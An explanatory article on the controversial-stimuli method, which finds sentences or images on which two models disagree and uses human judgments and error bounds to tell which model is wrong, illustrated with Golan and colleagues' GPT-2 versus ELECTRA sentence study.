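# Controversial stimuli: finding language model errors through disagreement between models

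## What is a controversial stimulus, and why use one?

A controversial stimulus is an input, such as a sentence or an image, on which two computer models make clearly conflicting predictions. Researchers find or create such inputs, show them to people, and use the people's answers to determine which model is wrong. Vision scientists developed the method to compare neural networks as theories of how people recognise objects. Other researchers have since applied it to language models, chatbots and the models that score chatbots' answers.

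For example, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, gave two sentences from Reddit to two language models, GPT-2 and ELECTRA, and then to ten people.

| Sentence | GPT-2 | ELECTRA | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust is generally caused by salt and sand. | −50.72 | −38.54 | 10 |
| Where is Vernon Roche when you need him. | −32.26 | −58.26 | 0 |

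The figures for the models are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and the figure nearer to zero in each column belongs to the more probable sentence. GPT-2 ranked the question about Vernon Roche (a character in the Witcher video games) above the statement about rust, and ELECTRA ranked them the other way round. Two sentences that two models rank in opposite orders are a controversial sentence pair. All ten people chose the statement about rust, so GPT-2 was wrong on this pair.

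### How a language model gives a sentence a number

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), gives the example of an unfinished sentence that describes the water of Walden Pond as "so beautifully ...". A reader expects "blue", "green" or "clear" to come next, and would be surprised by "refrigerator". A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which it learns by training on large collections of text.

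Sentence probability builds on these single steps. For GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, the calculation starts with the probability of the first word, multiplies it by the probability of the second word given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying:

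log p(sentence) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word 8 | words 1 to 7)

The vertical bar means "given". GPT-2 actually works through tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the sum has the same form. A probability never exceeds 1, so its logarithm never exceeds 0, which is why all the figures in the table are negative. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of one half adds −0.69 to the total and a word with a probability of one in a thousand adds −6.9, so one very unexpected word can lower the total as much as ten mildly unexpected ones.

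If the logarithms are again natural, the default in the study's software, GPT-2's −32.26 for the Vernon Roche question corresponds to a probability of about one in 100 trillion. Almost any particular eight-word sentence is improbable, so the comparison between the two sentences matters more. GPT-2's figures differ by 18.46, which makes the question about 100 million times as probable as the statement, or roughly a factor of ten for each of the eight words. ELECTRA's figures differ by 19.72 in the other direction, making the statement about 370 million times as probable as the question.

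ELECTRA needs a different calculation because it was not trained to predict text from left to right. During training, one network filled in missing words, and a second learned to detect which words in the result were replacements. To estimate a sentence's probability, Golan and colleagues started from eight blanks, filled in the real words in a random order, and added up the log probability of each word given those already in place. They then averaged the totals from 100 random orders. ELECTRA's figures are therefore a somewhat different kind of estimate from GPT-2's, and models also differ in how they spread probability over sentences. Comparing −50.72 in one column with −38.54 in the other would mean little, so the test uses only the order within each column.

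### What the people judged

To call GPT-2 wrong, one needs a ground truth, the answer taken as correct. There is no answer key for the probability of English sentences, and nobody can make one by counting, because most eight-word sentences appear once or never in any collection of text. The study used human judgment instead. It recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States, divided them into ten groups of ten, and gave each group its own set of sentence pairs, so a sentence could get at most ten votes.

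Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) reproduce the participants' instructions in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, the preprint of the same study. Participants had to choose the sentence they were "more likely to encounter in the world, as either speech or written text", and mark their confidence on a three-level scale. The instructions included two worked examples. A sentence about drinking water before leaving should be chosen over one about puppies riding on horses, because the first situation is more common. "It is the only thing I think about" should be chosen over "I want have fun with my friends today", because the second contains a grammatical error. The judgment therefore combines at least two things, how ordinary the situation is and how well formed the sentence is, and participants had to decide for themselves how to weigh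 them.

If ten people chose between the two sentences by tossing coins, all ten would pick the rust sentence once in 1,024 tries on average, so the unanimous vote is strong evidence of a real preference. But the pair is not typical, because it comes from a table of each model's worst failures, where unanimous votes against the model are expected. Over the whole experiment, GPT-2 matched people's choices better than any of the other eight models did.

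Another possible objection is that the ten participants may never have heard of Vernon Roche, whose name is familiar enough on Reddit. This matters somewhat if the aim is to predict what people write on Reddit, but much less if it is to predict how people judge sentences, which is what the study set out to test. The vote also doesn't explain the mistake. Golan and colleagues point out that their results expose failed predictions but don't readily show where the failures come from, because the models differ in training text, design and training task all at once.

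### Why ordinary test items separate models poorly

Drawing sentences at random is an inefficient way to compare two models, because both models would give the same answer for most of them.

One reason to use controversial stimuli is that two accurate models must both be right on most ordinary test questions. Suppose one model answers 92 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90. The first gets 8 wrong and the second gets 10 wrong, so even if they never fail on the same question, both are right on 82. If their failures overlap as much as possible, only 2 questions remain on which one model is right and the other wrong. In general, two models with accuracies *a* and *b* must both be right on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the items, and this minimum rises as the models improve.

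Current models have reached this point on many standard tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language model tests with the statistical uncertainty of those scores. It rated 29 of the tests as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the gap was so small relative to the uncertainty that the test no longer reliably separates the top models.

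Larger tests were less saturated in that survey, so one remedy is to add questions. This works well when a computer can mark answers against a key, but it is inefficient when people must judge every item, because most of their work would go into items that don't distinguish between the models.

Similar training pushes language models towards agreement as well. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained models of three quite different designs on the same web text and compared the log probabilities they gave to words in natural (human-written) sentences. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onward, the log probabilities from different designs correlated at 0.93 or more, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match. Three simple properties of a word together accounted for up to 98% of the variation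 in these log probabilities: how frequent it is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. Any competent model will learn regularities like these, and typical text is full of them.

These models were small and trained on identical text, and both conditions favour agreement. Even with a correlation of 0.93, two models can rank some sentences in opposite orders, but randomly chosen sentences seldom show this clearly. In the sentence study, Golan and colleagues found that two models ranked a random pair of sentences the same way 84.5% of the time on average. If human judges saw 100 such pairs, about 15 would help to choose between any two models.

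Models that give the same answers are not necessarily equally good and may need further comparison, as Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Controversial stimuli*. For example, a network might sort photographs into pets and wild animals. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could score very well by detecting traces of the camera and nothing about the animal. On ordinary photographs, its answers would match those of a network that relies on the animal's shape. The two would disagree on a phone picture of a lion, but a test made of ordinary photographs contains few of those.

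### Search, stop, then ask

The method has three stages, and their order matters. First, a computer searches for inputs on which two models disagree, using only the models' outputs. It may go through a large collection of existing text or images, or it may alter an input step by step. In one case from the image study, the program started from random noise and adjusted the picture over 373 steps, until one network classified it as a 7 and another as a 3.

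People see the stimuli only after the search has stopped and the set is fixed. The researchers then compare people's answers with the two models' predictions. The answers cannot match both predictions, so at least one model has made an error. Both models may be wrong. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte gives the example of an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, but that looks like nothing to people.

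Using a computer to search for stimuli saves people a lot of work. After a first round of filtering, the Reddit sentences in the language study could still form about 3.67 billion pairs. A computer can use the models' scores to find the most promising pairs, and people then judge a few hundred of them.

Searching for disagreement between models also avoids an assumption behind an older technique, the adversarial example, which is an input made to cause an error in a single model. Typically a researcher takes an image with a known label, changes it slightly until the model's answer flips, and assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same. This is safe when the change to the pixels is minute, but may be false when the change is larger. A 3 altered far enough can look like a 7 to people too, in which case the model has made no error. The assumption is harder to rely on with text, because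 a reader can see every changed word and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers can search for disagreement without specifying the correct answer. The search also favours neither model, whereas an adversarial attack has a target from the start.

This method is efficient, but its stimuli don't represent ordinary text because they are chosen to make models disagree. A model that is wrong in half of these disagreements may still be right nearly all the time on everyday text. Results on controversial stimuli can rank models and expose particular errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often those errors occur in ordinary use.

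### From images to reward models

Statisticians were already designing experiments around the points where theories disagree by 1967, when Box and Hill published a method for doing so. The closest predecessor of controversial stimuli is the maximum differentiation competition, which Wang and Simoncelli introduced in 2008 for models that rate image quality. Their procedure alters an image so that one model's rating rises or falls while the other's stays the same.

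Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte defined the term in 2020 and applied the approach to networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. As engineering problems, both tasks were essentially solved, which made them a good place to test whether models with near-perfect scores recognise things as people do. Rakocevic's 2021 MIT thesis, *Synthesizing controversial sentences for testing the brain-predictivity of language models*, applied the idea to language, to distinguish between models whose predictions of brain activity were often correlated. The study with the rust sentence followed, as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. By then its models, which included GPT-2 from 2019 and ELECTRA from 2020, were already ageing, and a mistake about Vernon Roche is no guide to what the models of 2026 get wrong.

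Researchers later adapted the 2008 competition to chatbots, calling it the maximum discrepancy competition. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared eight chatbots by selecting the instructions to which two of them gave the most dissimilar answers. People then picked the better answer or declared a tie. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models in a similar way. Developers train reward models to score answers as people would, then use them to train other models. The judge in this study was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, instead of people, so the ranking directly shows how well each reward model agrees with Claude.

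Neuroscientists still use controversial stimuli to compare theories of the brain, which was their original purpose. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, announced in August 2026 (Kriegeskorte Lab, *New Publication*), connects controversial stimuli to the general statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment.

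## What does a disagreement between two models prove?

If a question has one correct answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of the models is wrong. This is true even when nobody knows the correct answer.

Suppose two models classify handwritten digits, and model A labels an image a 7 while model B labels it a 3. B is wrong if the image shows a 7, A is wrong if it shows a 3, and both are wrong if it shows anything else. So at least one model has made an error. Golan and colleagues point out in the image study that this conclusion doesn't depend on how one defines correctness.

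The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the same argument to language models that grade other models' work. If two such judges give different grades, they can't both be fully correct, but someone who sees only the grades can't tell which judge made the mistake. An answer key helps only if one trusts it. Corrada-Emmanuel treats the key as one more test taker because it may be wrong too. When people supply the key, the experiment identifies the model that departs from their judgment.

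### When the argument applies

The argument holds only if both models answer the same question, the question has a single correct answer, and each model has a real preference for its answer.

Two models' outputs can differ without contradicting each other. The networks in the image study could report more than one digit in an image. If A detected a 7 and B detected a 3 in an image that contained both, neither detection would be a mistake. Golan and colleagues therefore searched for images in which A detected a 7 and no 3, while B detected a 3 and no 7.

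Language models raise a similar difficulty. A poor method of calculating ELECTRA's sentence probabilities could make it seem to disagree with GPT-2 even if the models themselves agreed. Golan and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why GPT-2 outperformed ELECTRA and three similar models. To check their method, they generated new sentences on which it conflicted with a more popular method, and people's choices agreed much better with theirs.

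Two models can disagree without either making an error, because many questions have no single correct answer. For example, two chatbots might suggest different names for a cat, or two models might rank two equally probable sentences in opposite orders.

A preference is real if repeating the calculation would give the same result. Each of ELECTRA's figures is an average over 100 random orders, which give somewhat different totals. For RoBERTa, a model that needs the same kind of calculation, Golan and colleagues found that the standard deviation across orders was about 6% of the average. If ELECTRA's totals vary as much, a log probability of −50 would vary by about 3 from one order to the next, and the average over 100 orders would vary by about 0.3. ELECTRA preferred the rust sentence to the Vernon Roche question by 19.72, so another 100 orders would almost certainly give the same ranking.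 A preference of 0.2 could easily reverse, so a disagreement that depended on it would prove nothing.

Some researchers use a looser kind of disagreement, which can suggest an error but can't prove one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), one model answers a question, and a second model is used to measure how improbable the words of that answer are. On tests of academic knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this predicted wrong answers better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty. But a correct answer in unusual wording can also be improbable, and the second model never gives an answer of its own, so the two models don't strictly contradict each other.

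### Both models can be wrong, whether or not they disagree

When a question has only two possible answers, such as which of two sentences is more probable, exactly one of two disagreeing models is wrong. With three or more possible answers, both models may be wrong. This happened when Golan and colleagues paired networks that had learned only to assign labels to images. People could not recognize anything in many of the resulting images, so their answers were evidence against both networks.

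We can locate the errors by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each digit: "Does the picture contain a 7?" and "Does it contain a 3?" If the picture is meaningless, the network that detected a 7 and the network that detected a 3 are each wrong about the digit they detected and right about the other.

Agreement does not prove that the models are right or that they are wrong. If both networks detect a 7, they are both right or both wrong, and their outputs are the same either way. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares checks based on disagreement to smoke alarms, which can show that something is wrong but not what caused it. It also notes that such checks can never detect an error that the classifiers share. Shared errors can be common. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked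 pairs of language models to judge whether claims were true, and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

### How many errors must there be?

The same argument gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and disagree on 30. Each disagreement contains at least one error, so the models have made at least 30 errors between them. If both had made fewer than 15, the total would be below 30, so at least one model made 15 or more. For error rates *e*(A) and *e*(B) and a disagreement rate *d*:

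*e*(A) + *e*(B) ≥ *d*

For questions with two possible answers, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give an exact formula for the agreement rate. Written in terms of disagreement, it becomes:

*e*(A) + *e*(B) = *d* + 2 × *e*(both)

Here *e*(both) is the proportion of questions that both models get wrong. It counts twice because each such question adds one error to each model's total. The disagreement rate is easy to observe, but *e*(both) isn't, because when a question has only two options, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The table shows four of the many possibilities that fit the same 30 disagreements.

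| Both right | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both wrong | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 85 | 85 |

The total can be anywhere from 30 to 170 errors, so disagreement sets a minimum but barely limits the maximum.

The actual number of errors can be well above the minimum that disagreements prove. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the grades for 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, and they could choose either answer or declare a tie. They disagreed on 9 pairs, so they made at least 9 errors between them, and one of them made at least 5. GPT-4 made 11 errors and the panel made 10, judged by the votes of other human experts. Each disagreement can involve at most two errors, so the 9 disagreements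 account for at most 18 of these 21. The graders must therefore also have agreed on a wrong grade for at least 2 of the other 16 pairs.

The bound can be applied to the sentence study without any human judgments. On average, two of the study's nine models disagreed on 15.5% of random sentence pairs. If each pair has one correct ranking, the nine models' average error rate on random pairs must be at least half of that, or 7.75%. When a set contains only pairs on which two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong on each pair, so their error rates add up to 100%. If one model is right on 70% of these pairs, the other is right on 30%. A score below 50% on such a set therefore isn't evidence that a model does worse than chance on ordinary text.

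It is possible to raise the minimum if one knows more about the models. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, consider two classifiers that the same algorithm produces from separate random samples of training data. Each has the same chance *p* of getting a particular item wrong. They disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). With probability *p*², both are wrong. Some shared errors are therefore to be expected, and averaging over all items gives a higher minimum for the algorithm's error rate *e*:

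*e* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

For a disagreement rate of 30%, the minimum is 18.4% instead of 15%. Madani and colleagues also note that disagreement is useless as a guide to error in the extreme case of an algorithm that always gives the same answer, because it never disagrees with itself, however often it is wrong.

*Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) measured how often two networks disagree when they differ only in the random numbers used during training. The disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the networks' error rate, but it was close to the error rate. On questions with two possible answers, this would mean that two networks that are each wrong 10% of the time disagree on 10% of questions and are both wrong on 5%. They would then share half of their errors, and the bound would account for only half of the total.

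The questions on which two models disagree are enough to show which model is more accurate, though not how accurate either one is. When the models agree on a question, both are right or both are wrong, so the question adds the same amount to both scores. In the example of 100 questions, suppose people judge only the 30 disagreements and find that A is right on 20 and B on 10. A must then have 10 more correct answers than B over all 100 questions. Judging the other 70 would show how accurate each model is, but it wouldn't change that difference.

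### Why the search can do without the correct answer

A program that searches for controversial stimuli needs a score that rises as two models come into conflict. In the image study, Golan and colleagues used the following score for an image that A should classify as a 7 and B as a 3:

score = the smallest of *p*A(7), 1 − *p*A(3), *p*B(3) and 1 − *p*B(7)

Here *p*A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7, and the other terms are defined the same way. Suppose A gives 0.96 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.88 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7. The four numbers are then 0.96, 0.95 (1 − 0.05), 0.88 and 0.90 (1 − 0.10), and the score is the smallest of them, 0.88. An image can therefore score high only if both models are confident. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

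All four numbers come from the models, and none depends on what the image really shows, so the program can calculate the score after every small change to the image. A search for errors would also need the correct answer at each step. For the image that took 373 steps to produce, people would have to judge hundreds of versions, most of them nearly identical.

The search will fail if both models draw the boundary between 3s and 7s in exactly the same place, because no image will make them disagree about those digits. If the search succeeds, at least one of the models must be wrong about the image it finds.

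Golan and colleagues define an adversarial example as a stimulus that is controversial between a model and an "oracle", a source that always gives the true label. By this definition, every controversial stimulus is an adversarial example for at least one of the two models. Some adversarial examples are not controversial, however, because an input that fools both models in the same way causes no disagreement between them.

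No real oracle is available during the search, so adversarial methods assume that the change doesn't affect the correct answer. With text, researchers try to ensure this by flipping a single character, changing a word's number or gender, or replacing a word with a synonym. According to Golan and colleagues, many of these methods fail to preserve the meaning. For example, a program might replace "simple" with "simplistic" in a film review that praises "a simple story". This turns the praise into criticism, so a classifier that changed its rating from positive to negative would be right, but the program would count the new rating as an error.

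Red-teaming uses a classifier in place of the missing oracle. One language model writes inputs that might provoke a bad output from another, and the classifier picks out the outputs that are bad. The results therefore depend on the classifier, and if it doesn't recognise some kind of harmful answer, the search won't report any examples of it. But red-teaming needs only one model to test, and it can find an error that every model makes, provided the classifier recognises it.

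People can also search for errors themselves. On Dynabench, a platform for collecting difficult test items, they rewrite an input until the model gets it wrong while other people still get it right. This provides a human answer for every item, but people also spend effort on attempts that fail. Golan and colleagues call the approach slow and costly, and add that the writers' ideas about how the model works limit what they find. For example, a writer who believes that a model struggles with negation will write sentences with negation. A program that compares two models is not limited by such beliefs, but it can find only errors that the two models don't share.

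Software engineers had already used disagreement in this way. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes their problem of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, reduced this problem for compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The method was to generate random C programs, give each one to several compilers, and flag any program that produced different results. Computers could run millions of these tests, and people had to examine only the few with conflicting results. Random testing exposed bugs such as a compiler's rejection of the valid expression 1==1==1.

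McKeeman also had to deal with disagreements in which no compiler was wrong. The C standard leaves some behaviour undefined, such as what happens when a program shifts the bits of a number by more places than the number has. Two compilers can treat such a program differently and both be correct. When results differed, the testing system ran the program again with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the rules of the language. It also printed only a few digits of decimal numbers, so that tiny rounding differences wouldn't count as disagreements. These precautions correspond to the requirements of a single correct answer and a real preference. Unlike researchers who compare sentence probabilities, compiler engineers can usually look up the correct behaviour in the C standard.

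### How much can one person's answer reveal?

People don't all give the same answer, so a model of human judgment should predict how likely each choice is. The argument so far left this out by treating a model's answer as either right or wrong. When a model predicts probabilities, a single human answer rarely refutes it, but the answer can make one model more credible than another. Before asking a question, a researcher can use the expected information gain to estimate how much they will learn from the answer.

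Suppose model A predicts that a person will choose sentence 1 with probability 0.9, and model B predicts 0.1. A researcher who considers the two models equally likely to be right has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. If the person chooses sentence 1, Bayes's rule gives the new probability that A is the right model:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The remaining uncertainty, or entropy, is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), where *q* is the new probability. For *q* = 0.9, this is 0.47 bits. If the person chooses sentence 2, B has the probability of 0.9 instead, and 0.47 bits again remain. Either answer removes about 0.53 bits.

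Now suppose A predicts 0.9 and B predicts 0.8. Both models predict that the person will choose sentence 1, and averaging their predictions gives this an 85% chance. If it happens, the probability of A rises only from 50% to 53%, and almost the whole bit of uncertainty remains. If the person chooses sentence 2, the probability of A falls to 33%, and 0.92 bits remain. The expected gain is about 0.014 bits, while the controversial pair's expected gain is about 37 times as large.

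| A's prediction for sentence 1 | B's prediction for sentence 1 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.014 |

The middle rows show that confidence matters as well as disagreement. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 favour different sentences, but both are so close to 0.5 that one answer provides little evidence about either model. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.6 favour the same sentence but yield seven times as much information, because a person choosing the other sentence would be strong evidence against the confident model. A search should therefore look for cases where both models are confident and their predictions conflict. The threshold of 0.75 in the image study selected for such cases.

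Statisticians worked out this reasoning for experiments in science and engineering. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Hunter and Reiner, who proposed in 1965 that the next experiment be the one where rival models' predictions differ most. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) developed a procedure that recalculates, after each result, which experiment would be most informative. It objected that the size of a difference means little unless we know how uncertain the predictions are and how noisy the measurements will be, and proposed measuring the expected change in entropy instead.

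In practice, Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on that change, which is easier to calculate. Olofsson and colleagues report that other statisticians found this choice odd, since a lower bound would guarantee at least some gain. For the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the upper bound is 1.27 bits, although the researcher has only one bit of uncertainty to lose. There are also objections to entropy itself as a goal. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) points out that the criterion can favour one experiment even when another is always more likely to lead to the right conclusion.

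The calculation also assumes that one of the models is right. Suppose 100 people each judge a sentence pair for which A predicts a 0.9 probability of choosing sentence 1 and B predicts 0.1, and only 60 people choose sentence 1. The evidence would favour A by odds of about 10¹⁹ to 1, even though A predicted 90 such choices and was also badly wrong. Olofsson and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to test each model separately against the data so that the researcher can reject all of them.

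Choosing experiments in this way has saved effort in practice. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) compared three models of how people choose between options with unknown rewards. The researchers used expected information gain to set the rewards, then ran the experiment with real participants. Their designs were more efficient than standard designs at identifying which model best described each person.

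Golan and colleagues call expected information gain the ideal criterion for choosing controversial images, but they didn't use it, because it would have required strong assumptions about how a network's output relates to people's answers. Language models present the same problem. GPT-2 made the Vernon Roche question about 100 million times as probable as the statement about rust, but it would be absurd to conclude that only one person in 100 million would choose the statement. To calculate the information gain, a researcher would first have to decide how to turn that ratio into a probability that a person chooses the question, such as 0.9 or 0.99. A researcher can avoid this decision by searching for pairs of sentences that the two models rank in opposite orders by a wide margin.

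## How are controversial sentences found or written?

Golan and colleagues selected some controversial sentence pairs from sentences people had written on Reddit. They produced others by replacing the words of a Reddit sentence one at a time until two models disagreed about the result.

Every sentence had eight words. Longer sentences tend to be less probable simply because they have more words, so a fixed length keeps word count from deciding the comparison. Eight words are enough for common constructions and a meaningful idea, but they leave little room to test long-distance grammatical links, such as agreement between a verb and a subject a dozen words earlier.

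### Selecting pairs from Reddit

The researchers started with 231,725 eight-word sentences from Reddit comments. They had already removed obvious spelling errors, inappropriate language and words missing from the training text of their simpler models. They calculated the log probability of each sentence under all nine models.

Log probabilities from different models are on different scales. The 2-gram model, one of the nine, predicts each word only from the word before it. In the study's published examples, it gives even the sentences it favours log probabilities below −100, while RoBERTa's for similar sentences are mostly between −45 and −70. The researchers therefore replaced each log probability with the sentence's rank among all the sentences for that model, from 0 for the least probable to 1 for the most probable, with 0.5 as the median.

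The researchers kept a sentence only if one model ranked it below the median and another ranked it at or above the median. They also dropped sentences that repeated any word other than a preposition. From the remaining 85,749 sentences, they aimed to select 360 sentence pairs, ten for each of the 36 possible pairings of the nine models.

The selection rule sets a different target for each model. Applied to the rust and Vernon Roche sentences, it looks like this:

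| Sentence | Rank in GPT-2 | Rank in ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Rust is generally caused by salt and sand. | as low as possible | at least 0.5 |
| Where is Vernon Roche when you need him. | at least 0.5 | as low as possible |

The program minimises the sum of the two ranks marked "as low as possible", while keeping the other two at or above the median. Any pair in which both low ranks fall below 0.5 is controversial, because each model then ranks a different sentence higher. The program favours sentences that one model ranks as very improbable, but it only requires the other model to rank them as more probable than most.

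The researchers chose all 360 sentence pairs together, because the same sentence might be the best choice for several pairs of models and the experiment could use it only once. They used integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions under fixed rules. Each decision was whether to put a given sentence in a given place in a given pair, which makes about 62 million decisions. The rules were that every pair must have two sentences and that no sentence may appear twice. According to dpmlab's *contstimlang*, the public code for the study, the selection takes about an hour on a modern workstation, though it may need a lot of memory.

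Other researchers had already selected test items from a large pool in this way. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma et al. built a database of 94,880 distorted photographs and used a program to pick the pairs that best separated 16 models of image quality. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) extended the idea to image classifiers and unlabelled photographs.

The advantage of selecting sentences is that somebody really wrote them, although that doesn't guarantee good English. One of the Reddit sentences in the experiment was "Sounds like you were used both a dog." The main drawback is that selection can find only the disagreements in the collection. The study's vocabulary of 29,157 words allows about 5 × 10³⁵ possible eight-word sequences, and the collection covers almost none of them.

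### Rewriting a sentence one word at a time

To get beyond the collection, the researchers wrote a program that starts from a natural sentence and changes it. It gives the two models different roles. The rejecting model's probability should fall as far as possible, while the accepting model's probability must not fall below its value for the original sentence. In symbols, the program looks for the sentence *s* that minimises

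log p(*s* | rejecting model)

subject to the condition

log p(*s* | accepting model) ≥ log p(original | accepting model)

Here the bar means "according to". The program then returns to the original sentence and repeats the search with the roles reversed. This produces a triplet of one natural sentence and two synthetic ones.

Golan and colleagues illustrate this with the Reddit sentence "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". With GPT-2 as the rejecting model and ELECTRA as the accepting model, the program changed five of the eight words and produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigns the new sentence a much lower probability than the original, while ELECTRA assigns it a probability at least as high. With the roles reversed, the program changed three words and produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". ELECTRA assigns this sentence a lower probability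 than the original, and GPT-2 assigns it a slightly higher one.

The two synthetic sentences are certain to form a controversial pair. GPT-2 assigns the Diddy sentence a probability at least as high as the original's, and it assigns the original a higher probability than the "Nothing" sentence, so its probability for Diddy must be higher than for "Nothing". By the same reasoning, ELECTRA's probability must be higher for "Nothing" than for Diddy. This works for any two models, as long as the program lowers the probability from the model meant to reject the sentence in both searches.

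The search itself is a simple loop:

1. Pick one of the eight positions. The order is random, but the program visits every position once before it visits any position a second time.
2. Look through the vocabulary for the word that, put in this position, would lower the rejecting model's probability the most without breaking the condition on the accepting model.
3. If such a word exists, make the replacement. If no word lowers the probability, count a failed attempt.
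4. Stop after eight failed attempts in a row.

When the program reaches the last word of the Luke sentence, for example, it considers replacing "winning" with "grappling" or one of thousands of other words. It cannot reuse a word already in the sentence, except for 42 determiners and prepositions such as "the" and "with". This exception allowed "an" to appear twice in one of the experiment's sentences, "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope."

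The vocabulary had to suit all nine models. Transformers such as GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA can process any word by splitting it into pieces, but the simpler models can process only whole words that appeared in their training data. The researchers took the words in SUBTLEX, a database of word frequencies, and removed any that occurred fewer than 300 times in the 300 million words they had trained the simpler models on. This prevents the models from disagreeing just because a word was rare in one model's training data.

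The procedure does not require the result to be grammatical or to make sense. The only check is that the accepting model must give it at least the probability of the original sentence. This threshold stays fixed throughout the search, so if one replacement raises the probability, the program can then put a stranger word somewhere else. A weak accepting model therefore allows a lot of nonsense. With the 2-gram model accepting and ELECTRA rejecting, the program produced "One versed in circumference of highschool I rambled."

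The loop can also miss a sentence that it could reach only by changing two words together, because it changes one word at a time and never makes a change that raises the rejecting model's probability. Golan and colleagues found that starting from natural sentences with a lower than average probability typically led to more controversial results. This is probably because a less probable original sets a lower minimum for the accepting model's probability.

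### Choosing ten triplets out of a hundred

For each pair of models, the researchers produced 100 triplets and kept ten. They ranked the triplets with a controversiality score. If model A rejects the synthetic sentence *s*₁ and model B rejects *s*₂, the score is

[log p(original | A) − log p(*s*₁ | A)] + [log p(original | B) − log p(*s*₂ | B)]

Each bracket is the amount by which a model's log probability fell in the search where it was the rejecting model. If A's log probability fell from −45 to −60 and B's fell from −40 to −62, the score would be 15 + 22 = 37.

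The score also sets a minimum for how strongly the models disagree about the two synthetic sentences. A finds *s*₂ at least as probable as the original, so its preference for *s*₂ over *s*₁ is at least as large as the first bracket. B's preference for *s*₁ over *s*₂ is at least as large as the second. The antelope sentence shows how large these preferences can be:

| Sentence | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
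| You can reach his stories on an instant. | −64.92 | −59.98 |
| Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope. | −40.45 | −90.87 |

GPT-2 rates the antelope sentence 24.47 higher than the other sentence, and RoBERTa rates the other sentence 30.89 higher. These differences add up to 55.36, so the triplet's score was at most 55.36.

Because the score is a sum, a large fall in one model can make up for a small fall in the other. Falls of 35 and 2 score the same as falls of 20 and 17, although in the first case one model barely distinguishes the synthetic sentence from the original. The score in the image study was the smallest of four numbers, so a large number could not make up for a small one.

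Keeping the ten highest-scoring triplets would have selected mostly improbable starting sentences, so the researchers divided natural sentences into ten equal groups, or deciles, by their probability under each model. For each of the two models, exactly one of the ten chosen triplets had to start from a sentence in each decile. The researchers used integer programming again to choose, from 100 triplets, the ten that met this condition with the highest total score.

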